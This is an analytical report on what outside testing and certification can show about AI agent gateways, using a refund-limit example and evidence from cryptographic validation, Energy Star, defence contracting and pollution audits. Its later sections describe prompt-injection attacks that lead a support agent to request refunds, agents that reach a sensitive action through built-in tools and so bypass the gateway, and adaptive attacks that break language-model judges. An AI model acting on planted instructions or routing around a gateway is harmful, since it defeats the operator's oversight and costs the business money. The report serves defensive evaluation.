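This supports part of claim 3, that nobody can alter the records undetected. An accredited laboratory has checked that the signature algorithm works correctly, that keys come from an adequate source of randomness, and that the module handles them as the rules require. An outsider without the key who changes $450 to $150 in a stored receipt should not be able to produce a matching signature. Vendors that write their own signing code can get the algorithm, the randomness or the key handling wrong without noticing, and few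 customers could tell.

The rest of claim 3 depends on steps outside the boundary. The library signs whatever the gateway gives it. With the two-amount flaw, the gateway would write a receipt for a permitted $150 refund while the tool paid $450, and the library would sign it correctly. An auditor who checked years later would find a valid signature on a record of something that did not happen. A dishonest administrator who can request signatures from the library could also build a false history, even if the key never leaves the module. If someone deletes the newest receipts, the remaining signatures still verify, so the gateway needs another way to reveal the loss. NIST states that there is "no assurance" that a product uses an embedded module correctly, because this is outside the scope of validation.

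Several manufacturers sold encrypted USB drives whose cryptographic modules had FIPS 140-2 validation. In 2010, the German security company SySS showed that it could open some of them without the password. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive an unlocking message. That message was the same whatever the password, so an attacker could unlock the drive just by sending it. The encryption was sound, but the decision to unlock depended on software on the host computer. A gateway similarly depends on the code that decides what to sign.

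Validation does not cover whether every tool call passes through the gateway (claim 1), whether the refund limit holds (claim 2) or whether the gateway detects hidden instructions (claim 4), because all of that happens outside the boundary. Replacing the Level 1 library with a Level 4 hardware module would make the signing key much harder to steal but would add no evidence for these claims.

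## What does outside testing catch, and what does it miss?

Outside testing catches many mistakes that vendors miss and stops some false claims. It is less reliable when the company being tested chooses and pays the tester, and it has missed serious flaws for years, even in highly certified chips. Agent gateways are too new to have a track record, so the evidence comes from cryptography, household appliances, defence contracting and factory pollution.

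### Flaws that laboratories found first

FIPS 140 validation offers the most direct evidence of what outside testing catches. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports figures that Annabelle Lee, who ran the validation programme at NIST, presented that October. Laboratories had found flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management in 80 of the 164 cryptographic modules that vendors submitted, and security flaws in 88 of 332 implementations of individual algorithms.

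By 2011 the rate had risen for modules and fallen for algorithms. NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a handout from that year, reports that vendors corrected security flaws in 61% of modules during testing. For algorithms, NIST's *CAVP handout* gives 8%, down from about 27% in 2002. One possible reason is that an algorithm has known right answers, so a vendor can check its own work fairly well before paying a laboratory. A module also has to manage keys, test itself and control who may use it, and a vendor has less to check those functions against.

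These counts are useful because they describe flaws that were in a module when the vendor submitted it and were gone when customers could buy the validated version. A vendor that pays for testing presumably thinks its module is nearly ready. If all the vendors in the 2002 count had published self-declarations on the day they submitted their modules, about half of the declarations would have been wrong, even if no vendor had lied. The vendor of the refund gateway could easily make the same mistake, sincerely believing that its $200 limit works because it has never thought of a call with two amount fields.

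NIST concluded that without the programme, federal buyers would get sound cryptography less than half the time. That is slightly overstated, since some vendors would have found their mistakes later without help, and some may submit unfinished modules because they expect the laboratory to find the flaws. The percentages also treat all flaws alike, so a predictable key generator counts the same as a weak tamper seal, and they leave out any flaws the laboratories missed.

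### Fifteen invented products

NIST's counts cover vendors that volunteered for outside testing. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, mostly took manufacturers' word when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested it. GAO set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and got access to the logos before they had an approved product, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010).

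The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". The investigators had submitted it through an automated online form, and a person checked entries only if the numbers seemed odd. The clock's energy figures were plausible, and officials conceded that probably no one had read the description. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Officials did question the figure for a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% better than anything on the list, but Energy Star approved it after the investigators confirmed the figure by email.

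Only four of the 20 products needed any verification by an outside party:

| Invented product | Outside proof required | What Energy Star did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | A listing with the industry's testing institute | Asked the institute, which had never tested the fan | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Results from an accredited laboratory | Followed up on the requirement | Rejected |
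| Room air cleaner | A file number from a safety laboratory | Accepted an email from the manufacturer instead | Approved |
| Decorative light string | Results from an accredited laboratory (the investigators invented one) | Had not replied when the investigation ended | No decision |

The outside check worked both times officials followed it up, and failed when they accepted the manufacturer's assurance. An outside check that nobody confirms amounts to another self-declaration. A buyer of an agent gateway can follow up by looking up the certificate in the issuer's register instead of trusting the logo.

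GAO's result measures how easily a determined liar could get the label, not how many labelled products were bad, because all 20 products were fakes that GAO designed to look acceptable on paper. GAO also left out the checks made after a product goes on sale. Officials argued that these checks, together with companies testing their rivals' products, kept manufacturers honest. Two cases give this argument some support. After complaints from competitors and a long dispute over test methods, the Department of Energy ordered LG to take the label off some refrigerators. In the other case, a government investigation led Haier to conclude that a faulty part might have made four freezer models use more energy than it had reported. But checks of this kind happen after people have bought the product, and they depend on rivals being able to buy and measure it, which is simple with a refrigerator but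 harder with a gateway inside someone else's network.

Energy Star moved to third-party certification after GAO's report. The agencies had already published a plan for independent testing in December 2009, three months before the report, so the idea didn't originate with GAO, but the report probably added urgency. In *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, Wendt calls the report embarrassing and describes the changes to standards and certification that followed.

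### Defence contractors that score themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, and contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 computer security requirements. For years the department put the requirements in contracts and mostly relied on companies to comply. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not implement them consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) the same year to move away from what the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) calls a "self-attestation" model.

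The department's scoring method (DoD, 2020) already gives self-assessed scores a confidence level of "Low" because the companies generate them. Government staff carry out the next level of assessment. This labelling is sensible, and gateway ladders could copy it at no cost. However, the label reflects only where a score comes from. Neither it nor the inspector general's finding measures how far companies' scores exceed what a government assessor would find on the same systems.

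A survey reported by MeriTalk gives a rough idea of how well contractors judge their own readiness. Among those that had gone through a third-party assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, and 97% had used an outside adviser or service provider to prepare. If the answers are accurate, more than a third of these companies did not pass first time, despite expensive help and good reason to wait until they were ready. The true share could be higher, because companies may prefer not to admit a failure.

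The second phase of CMMC was supposed to require outside assessment of many more contractors, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon kept the self-assessments but dropped the planned third-party certification requirement while it reviewed the programme. In September officials were still working through more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which supported the pause. For now, the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

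The objection was mostly to the burden. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and in 2021 it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. This suggests that a scheme can lose support if its smaller members cannot afford it, even if it has the better evidence on its side. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also wanted less emphasis on assessments made at a single point in time. That complaint would apply more strongly to gateways, which change faster than a contractor's office network.

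Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) summarises an inspector general's audit of how the Department of Defense authorised assessment companies. The audit found that the department had not effectively carried out the procedures meant to ensure that companies met all the eligibility requirements before being authorised. A contractor could therefore hold a certificate from an authorised assessor whose eligibility nobody had properly confirmed.

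### When the applicant chooses the checker

A fully qualified assessor can still have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that tested what happened when plants lost that control.

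One randomly chosen group of plants stayed under the old rules. In the other group, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. The new rules made false reports of compliance much rarer. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to give them a false pass. Plants were assigned to the old or new rules at random, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the results. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the auditors' assignment, pay and monitoring all changed together.

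The auditors under Gujarat's old rules were all third parties. Vendors under Common Criteria and FIPS 140 also choose and pay their laboratories, and *sec-certs*, a large study of certified products (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), calls this a conflict of interest. The official review of each laboratory's report is a real check, though a weaker one than Gujarat's repeat measurements, because only someone who measures again will notice a false but plausible figure.

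A lenient certifier can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, studied websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified sites for a fee and did little to verify what they told it. He checked the sites against independent data on spam, unwanted software and other mistreatment of visitors. Sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. This is probably because dubious sites gain more from a seal than reputable ones do, so they apply more often when it is easy to get. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, did not show the same pattern.

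This correlation doesn't show that the seal made any website worse, but it does show that sites with a label can be worse on average than sites without one. The same could happen with AARM's Aligned status, because a company gets it by submitting a request. It is unknown whether it has happened, and well-known vendors have their own reasons to be on the list, such as influence over a young specification.

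### Known flaws in certified products

All the evidence so far is about getting the label, but Janovsky and colleagues studied what happens to products afterwards. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates from the official website, along with thousands of reports and security targets, and wrote software to extract the assurance requirements from them.

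They then had to match the products to known vulnerabilities. NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists the products that each published vulnerability affects, but it does not use the names on certificates. The software therefore compared the two sets of names and accepted a match only if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the wording was similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were right.

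The software linked 362 of the 5,356 certificates, or just under 7%, to at least one vulnerability. Of these, 88 were active and 274 were archived. The share of products with flaws is certainly higher, because only 684 certificates matched any product name in the database, and a product may be missing because no one has reported a flaw there. Smart cards hardly appear because their makers don't normally report flaws through this channel, so the team left them out of the analysis that follows.

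About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public before the certificate date, so some of them should have been easy to find. A few of these may be wrong matches, and in other cases the vendor may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number. But one vendor took until three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were public beforehand. The other 59% became public only after the evaluation. The most common types were buffer overflows (in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory), poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information, much as in open-source software. The refund gateway's two-amount flaw would count as poor input checking, the second most common type.

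#### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products with stronger assurance requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that stronger requirements always went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no relationship.

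| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02, not statistically significant | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03, not statistically significant | −0.33 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Interface description (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
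| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06, no sign of fewer flaws | 0.14, no sign of milder flaws |

The EAL is almost no help in predicting how many vulnerabilities a product will turn out to have, and helps only a little in predicting how severe they will be. Its correlation with severity is −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking, too little for a buyer to rely on for any single product. The correlation is somewhat stronger for the vulnerability analysis component.

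Even that link may not come from the evaluation. Routers and firewalls certified under the exact-conformance profiles usually carry low-numbered components. They also face the internet, where flaws tend to get high severity scores. The type of product, rather than the laboratories' work, could therefore explain part of the correlation. The results also depend on the method. *Analyzing the security certifications landscape* (Jančár, Švenda and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, linked 615 of 5,107 certificates to vulnerabilities and found correlations of −0.12 with their number and −0.15 with their severity. Both correlations have the same direction as in the later version, but their relative sizes are quite different.

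Vendors with a proper process for fixing reported flaws may publish more of what they find, and this may be the only reason the flaw remediation row looks discouraging. The same problem affects the whole table, because a count of public vulnerabilities cannot distinguish a product with more flaws from one whose vendor discloses more of them.

#### What happens after a flaw comes to light

Certificates seldom ended early because of known flaws. The team found 43 that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn, and only two of those products had a known vulnerability. Some vendors used maintenance updates, which allow minor changes without a full re-evaluation. In one of the 25 updates that followed a newly disclosed vulnerability, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in the product and told users to keep it switched off. In several others, vendors argued that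 the flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation and gave their reasons only in documents that the public cannot read. EUCC's newer rules on handling vulnerabilities are stricter, but the data is from before they applied.

No comparable figures exist for FIPS 140. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) lists matching validated modules to vulnerabilities as one of the tasks the project was still failing at. For example, one entry in the vulnerability database named the same chip as a FIPS certificate but a different firmware version.

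### ROCA, EUCLEAK and the fast functions

Smart cards and security chips get the most demanding evaluations that Common Criteria schemes regularly perform, often against attackers with High attack potential. Researchers have still found flaws in them that let an attacker recover the secret key, which is among the most serious failures such a chip can have.

ROCA, which became public in 2017, was a flaw in a software library that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its chips. When the library generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and signing, it took a shortcut by picking prime numbers with a particular structure. This let an attacker work out the private key from the public one at several common key lengths. The keys otherwise worked normally, so a tester who signed a message and verified the signature would have seen nothing wrong. Germany's certification body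 had certified two versions of an Infineon chip with this library in 2012, so the flaw remained in certified products for about five years.

In June 2017 a confidential notice about two affected products went to all EU members. It named the company that had built the products but not Infineon, whose chip was inside them. Estonia, whose national identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, did not realise it had a problem until September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to them. A follow-up study by the same team, summarised on the sec-certs website, identified about a dozen certified components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on, so one missed flaw in such a component can undermine many certificates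 at once.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed a longer-lived flaw in another Infineon library. One step of a signature took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values, and an attacker could recover the signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step. The attack worked on the YubiKey 5, a popular device for secure logins, but the attacker had to get hold of the device, open it and use specialist equipment. The flaw had been in Infineon's products for more than a decade and had gone undetected through many evaluations at the highest grades, which are supposed to cover this kind of physical measurement.

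One likely reason so many evaluations missed the flaw is that they were not fully independent of one another. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's re-evaluations, and that its steps, tools and results are often confidential, so no one else can repeat the work. If the first evaluators decide that a piece of code is safe, later ones may have little reason to re-examine it, so ten evaluations of one library can provide little more assurance than one.

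In a third case, Minerva, the card's developer may have made the mistake, not the evaluators. The Athena IDProtect smart card had both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140-2 validation, but its signing operation leaked timing information. The card used a separately certified Atmel library with two sets of functions, "secure" and "fast". The security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against attacks that measure power use. The card's developers seem to have called the fast ones by accident. A gateway vendor could make a similar mistake in how it uses a validated signing library.

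The researchers could trace the cause only because Atmel's security target was public. Such publication is an advantage of certification even when certification fails to prevent flaws, and most self-declared tiers lack it. Publication can also help attackers. To attack Google's Titan security key, another team used public certification reports to find similar cards that were easier to practise on.

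### Does a failure prove that certification is worthless?

ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a certified product can be insecure, but they don't show that certification has no value. Showing that would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones, which hardly anyone has done. Just under 7% of the certificates in the sec-certs data had a known vulnerability. Nobody knows whether the figure for comparable uncertified products is closer to 3%, which would make certification look useless or worse, or to 15%, which would make it look good.

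Minerva reports the same kind of leak in the certified card and in five software libraries (libgcrypt, wolfSSL, MatrixSSL, SunEC and Crypto++). For the libraries, the researchers could read the source code and resolve the issue in a few emails. For the card, they had no source code, Athena no longer existed, and NXP, which had taken over the product, pointed to Atmel's library without giving details. Certification did not prevent the flaw here, and the secrecy around the card made it harder to deal with. This example counts against certification, but six products and one type of flaw are far too few for a general verdict.

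Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified products are unreliable because selection biases them in both directions. Certified products will have more known flaws simply because governments and banks buy them, which makes them more interesting to attackers and to researchers who want a well-known target. But a vendor that can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on an evaluation can probably also afford a good security team, so its products might be better than average even if the evaluation didn't improve them.

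Janovsky and colleagues counted flaws anywhere in a product, including in parts the certificate did not cover. They mention a network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network, so probably nobody tested its network connection. A flaw there would be a good reason to criticise the security target, but not the laboratory. This reasoning does not excuse the laboratories for ROCA or EUCLEAK, where the flaw was in the cryptography that the evaluation was meant to examine.

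Most importantly, anyone who judges the programme by its headlines will underestimate how much testing catches, because the public only sees the failures. Suppose laboratories test 100 modules, find flaws in 61 and get them repaired, and miss a serious flaw in ten. The 61 is NIST's figure from 2011, and the ten is invented. Over the next few years, the public will hear about the ten certified products that failed but not about the 61 repairs, because laboratories keep those confidential or report them only as a percentage.

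There is strong evidence that outside testing removes ordinary mistakes, because laboratories have found real flaws. The evidence that a higher EAL leads to safer products is weak. For claim 5, that the gateway withstands a skilled attacker, even the best available certificate would be evidence that testers seriously tried to break the product, but it would not guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

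### From refrigerators and chimneys to software

How much of this applies to agent gateways depends on the kind of claim. Two people can measure an appliance's energy use or a chimney's emissions and get nearly the same answer. The refund limit is similar, because anyone with access to the gateway can send a request for $450 and see what happens. GAO's lesson about following up on the evidence should therefore apply well to claim 2. It also applies to signatures on receipts, which a buyer can verify with the public key.

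Unlike pollution, resistance to attack can't be measured with an instrument. In Gujarat, the second team could show that an auditor's figure was false. But a second laboratory that finds a flaw in a gateway has not shown that the first one cheated, since the first may have looked hard and been unlucky. Repeat checks would therefore do less to keep evaluators honest about claim 5 than they did with pollution auditors. They might still be worth having, because the second laboratory may think of something the first did not.

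Software also changes more than appliances do, so the appliance evidence, if anything, overstates how long one test result would stay accurate for a gateway. A refrigerator model that passes its test in March will use about the same amount of electricity in October, and no attacker is studying how it passed. A gateway may have had a dozen releases by then, and attackers will have learned from each other.

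The incentives carry over to gateways more easily than the sizes of the effects do. Manufacturers, plant owners and software vendors all gain from a good label, and their examiners all like to be hired again. Energy Star approved 15 of 20 fake products, but that doesn't mean that three-quarters of self-declared gateway tiers are false, or that a gateway registry would approve the same share of fake products. The registry's rate could be measured as GAO did it, by applying with made-up gateways.

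## How much of an agent gateway can be evaluated?

A laboratory can evaluate most of the refund gateway the way it evaluates other security software. It is harder to evaluate whether every tool call passes through the gateway, because that depends on each customer's network and credentials. If the gateway also uses a language model to judge whether a refund seems appropriate, a laboratory can measure how often the model gets test cases right, but nobody yet knows how to show that the model will withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

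| Part of the gateway | Example | Possible evidence | Where the evidence applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, identity checks and signed records | Refusing refunds above $200 | Tests, code review and sometimes proofs | Every installation with the same version and settings |
| Complete mediation | Leaving the agent no other route to the payment provider | Checks of the network and credentials, and attempts to get round the gateway | One customer's installation, until it changes |
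| Judgments by a language model | Deciding whether a refund fits the agent's purpose | Error rates on test cases, and trial attacks | The model, instructions and kinds of request in the test |

### Rules, identity checks and records

A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same input. If a gateway with a $200 refund limit refuses a refund of $200.01 today, it will refuse the same call tomorrow unless someone changes the rule or the code around it. Evaluators can test values on either side of the limit, read the code and, for a small component, prove statements about every possible input.

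The answer also doesn't depend on which language model the agent uses. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks a signature on each user's message and ties every tool call to the latest verified message. Without the gateway, the models that completed the full evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, but with it, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models in the study. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

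Kodathala acknowledges that identity checks don't stop an attack that uses a legitimate user's authority. The shop's support agent has the refund role, so if a planted instruction makes it request a refund, the request will pass the identity check and only the $200 rule will limit the loss.

Signed records are also easy to test. An evaluator can edit a stored receipt or delete the newest one and check whether the verification software detects the change.

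#### What Agent Control Protocol's model checker covered

Among specifications for agent gateways, Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol offers the most detailed evidence for fixed rules. Fernandez used a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of steps allowed by a simplified description of a system and reports any that break a stated property. The properties checked were 11 invariants, which must hold in every state, and four temporal properties, which concern what eventually happens. For example, one invariant is that an agent in a cooldown period gets no approvals, and one temporal property is that an agent that floods the system with requests eventually gets a refusal.

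The main run covered one agent, three kinds of permission, two kinds of resource and at most seven recorded requests. It explored all 3,147,864 distinct states within those bounds and found no violations. A larger run with two agents and up to 11 requests also found no violations in almost 4.3 billion states, but it filled the disk after ten and a half hours and stopped before checking every state within its bounds. Fernandez avoids the phrase "formally verified" and states that the results do not prove correctness for unbounded executions.

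The model also omits parts of the real risk score, such as extra points for requests outside working hours or after a recent refusal. More importantly for the refund gateway, the model contains no payment amounts. The protocol checks payment limits separately, but the model checking did not cover that check, so these results provide no evidence for claim 2, that the gateway refuses refunds above the limit.

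A model checker also finds only violations of properties that someone has written down. In one of Fernandez's experiments, 11 harmless requests to read public data raised an agent's risk score so much that the protocol refused a later financial transfer it would otherwise have sent to a human for review. None of the 11 invariants rules this out. Fernandez fixed the fault in the next version of the risk rules and confirmed the fix by experiment, but left model checking it for future work.

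#### From a checked model to a running gateway

Even a perfect result for the model would leave the deployment unchecked. Fernandez assumes that the software implements the rules correctly and that nobody can delete its history. If several copies of the gateway share a database that is slow to synchronise, they may reach different decisions. For example, if the shop adds a rule that refunds to one customer may not exceed $200 a day, two copies could each receive a $150 request for the same customer at the same moment, find no earlier refunds and approve it.

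*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes several faults, all now fixed, in the code around the rules of a widely used open-source gateway. In one, a rule checked only the beginning of a very long request, but the gateway forwarded the whole request to the tool. As in the flaw with two amount fields, the gateway and the tool acted on different information. In another, both policies involved were correct, but the gateway could apply one tool server's permissive policy to a call that went to a different, restricted server.

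The current version makes the full text of a long request unavailable to rules, so they cannot mistake part of it for the whole. The outcome still depends on how the customer writes the rule. Guan notes that the gateway does not reject a request when it cannot evaluate a "deny" rule. A rule that denies refunds above $200 could therefore let through a refund whose amount the gateway could not read, whereas a rule that allows only refunds up to $200 would block it. A tester who sent only short, well-formed requests would see no difference between the two rules.

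These faults were all in the fixed part, so being fixed doesn't make it secure. The advantage is that once someone finds such a fault, the vendor can repair it and add a test that will catch it if it returns.

### Complete mediation

Testing can reveal a route around the gateway but cannot show that no other route exists. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. An evaluator therefore has to list everything the agent can reach and show that each route is closed or leads through the gateway.

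Such lists are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts the gateway inside an operating system for agents, originally claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths. It now withdraws that claim because six paths at one level of the system had no check. The replacement claim is narrower but more useful to a buyer, because it names the interfaces with complete coverage.

The agent's own software is often the problem. When Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent runtimes (the programs that run an agent) but left their built-in tools on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular agent systems and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Running these systems securely required detailed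 knowledge of them and careful configuration, which many customers will not manage.

Kodathala suggests three countermeasures: a program that checks the agent's configuration, a network set-up that blocks other outgoing traffic, and a credential broker. The broker keeps passwords and keys off the agent's machine and supplies them only after the gateway has approved a call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) also restricts each agent's outgoing traffic to named addresses. The broker is probably the most valuable countermeasure for the refund gateway. If only the gateway has the payment provider's key, a direct request from the agent will fail even when the network lets it through.

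A vendor could have a laboratory evaluate a reference installation with specified network settings and credentials. Each customer would then need to show only that its own installation matches, which is much less work than starting from scratch. An auditor at the shop could also try to reach the payment provider from the agent's machine and compare the provider's list of refunds with the gateway's receipts. If the agent made a refund that has no receipt, it probably bypassed the gateway. This comparison finds a bypass only after someone has used it, but unlike a network diagram, it shows what happened.

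### Judgments by a language model

Fixed rules cannot express everything an organization wants. AARM Core requires a gateway to check each action against the agent's stated purpose, which AARM calls intent alignment. A gateway might do this by giving a language model the conversation and the proposed call. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for software engineering agents, applies a fixed profile to the requests it covers and uses a language model to assess whether each remaining request is safe and necessary for the task.

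Suppose the refund gateway has a judge of this kind, meant to reject refunds that the conversation doesn't justify. The vendor gives it 300 unjustified requests and it rejects them all. The formula in Srivastava's framework then gives an upper bound of about 1% on the judge's failure rate at 95% confidence, because a judge that failed 1% of the time would reject all 300 only about 5% of the time.

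If the failure rate were 2%, 300 clean results would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the vendor can reasonably rule that rate out. At a failure rate of 0.5%, they would occur about 22% of the time, so that rate remains plausible. If the shop receives 10,000 unjustified requests a year, a 0.5% rate would mean 50 wrong approvals.

The bound holds only for requests drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If the vendor wrote its test cases in English and the shop's customers write in Spanish, the shop can learn very little from the 1% bound. The tests must also be independent. If the 300 requests are ten requests with 30 rewordings each, the vendor may have little more than ten independent tests, and with ten tests the bound is about 26%.

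#### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

An attacker chooses requests rather than drawing them at random from the vendor's distribution, and even one who drew at random could keep trying. If the true failure rate is just under 1%, which 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The bound is therefore reassuring about ordinary customers, but not about an attacker willing to make as many attempts as the vendor ran tests.

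Real attackers also learn from each refusal and improve their later attempts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to the defence. Some defences that rarely failed against the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, although these figures come from a small set of cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

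*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Some had failure rates below 1% against attacks carried over from a public competition. The researchers then used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks, and every target model became less resistant as the attackers became more capable. They had switched off the protections that surround Google's models, so a complete product might do better. But a gateway's judge is also a language model that reads untrusted text, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be immune.

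*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist planted instructions, states that a failed search for attacks is not evidence of robustness. An automated attack made no progress against most of the systems in that study, but the paper still limits its claims to fixed attacks. A vendor whose hired attackers found nothing could show similar caution by publishing how long they tried, what tools they used, and what they were allowed to know.

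### Seven gateways in three set-ups

*GatewayBench*, the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, shows how much a whole system's score depends on the parts around the gateway. The main experiments used 450 tasks in customer relations, finance and travel. A third were ordinary, a third were attacks through the user's own request, and a third were indirect attacks through tools or the data they return. Software checked the final state of each simulated environment to see whether the agent had done its task or the attacker's.

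The researchers ran every gateway with three combinations of language model and agent software. Four of the gateways show the agent a flat list of all its tools, while the other three make it search for tools. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of indirect attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Gateway | Tool access | GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's software | GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's software | GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw |
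|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Full list | 58.7 / 78.0 | 48.7 / 85.3 | 42.7 / 89.3 |
| Agentgateway | Full list | 61.3 / 73.3 | 46.0 / 86.7 | 41.3 / 84.0 |
| LiteLLM | Full list | 63.3 / 75.3 | 46.7 / 87.3 | 40.7 / 86.0 |
| Lunar | Full list | 58.7 / 74.7 | 47.3 / 89.3 | 45.3 / 87.3 |
| Enkrypt | Search | 11.3 / 23.3 | 38.0 / 86.7 | 17.3 / 63.3 |
| Strata | Search | 32.0 / 59.3 | 33.3 / 82.0 | 18.7 / 80.7 |
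| Bifrost | Search | 15.3 / 60.0 | 21.3 / 86.7 | 10.7 / 71.3 |

Enkrypt has the best security score in the first set-up (11.3%), but only because the weaker model got lost searching for tools. It completed less than a quarter of its ordinary tasks and failed at the attackers' tasks for the same reason. With the stronger model, Enkrypt became useful, but more than three times as many attacks succeeded. A label that reported only the 11.3% would credit the gateway with security that came from the agent's failure to complete tasks.

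Each attack figure in the table comes from a single run of 150 tasks, so chance alone could move it by about eight percentage points in either direction. With GPT-5.4, the best and worst of the four full-list gateways differ by only 2.7 points, or four tasks, which is too little to rank them.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the gateways in their default configurations and studied how the gateways present tools, not whether they enforce a customer's rules. A shop that adds a refund limit to any of the seven could block attacks that succeeded in the benchmark. The table is therefore evidence about how an agent behaves behind each gateway, but almost none about claim 2.

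### Equal scores, different guarantees

Two defences can also get the same score for different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences on 360 attacks and 20 legitimate tasks. One pair consisted of fixed checks. A gate required a confirmation recorded by the platform before any risky action, and a second check compared each call's details with a list of permitted values. The other pair combined a keyword filter with an instruction telling the model to ignore commands in outside content.

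Without a defence, a third of the attacks succeeded, but none did with either pair of defences. With the fixed checks, the model still proposed the harmful action in about half of the attacks, and the checks blocked it every time. With the instruction and filter, it proposed the action in 23% of the attacks, but mostly left out details such as the recipient, so nothing happened. The model could not influence the fixed checks, whereas the result with the instruction and filter depended on how one model happened to respond to one instruction. With the instruction and filter, the model also completed none of the 20 legitimate tasks.

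On a public banking benchmark with 576 attacks, the fixed checks let through 0.5% and the instruction and filter let through 1.9%, compared with 4.3% without a defence. The fixed checks may be better than the instruction and filter, but the difference could be due to chance. All three attacks that passed the fixed checks were password changes, which have no recipient for the rule to check. In the benchmark's travel, office and chat tasks, the fixed checks were not significantly better than no defence, because a legitimate recipient may not be on any list. Refunds are closer to the banking case, since a gateway can compare an amount with a limit and an order number with the shop's records.

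Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, proposes a scale for this difference, called Verification Autonomy Levels. It ranks a check by what its verdict rests on:

- **L0:** a language model's own statement
- **L1:** fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words
- **L2:** objective facts from an independent source, such as the result of running a program
- **L3 and L4:** a formal system that can show that no case is missing, for one property (L3) or a whole domain (L4)
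- **L5:** the same guarantee for any property whatever, which Yin considers impossible

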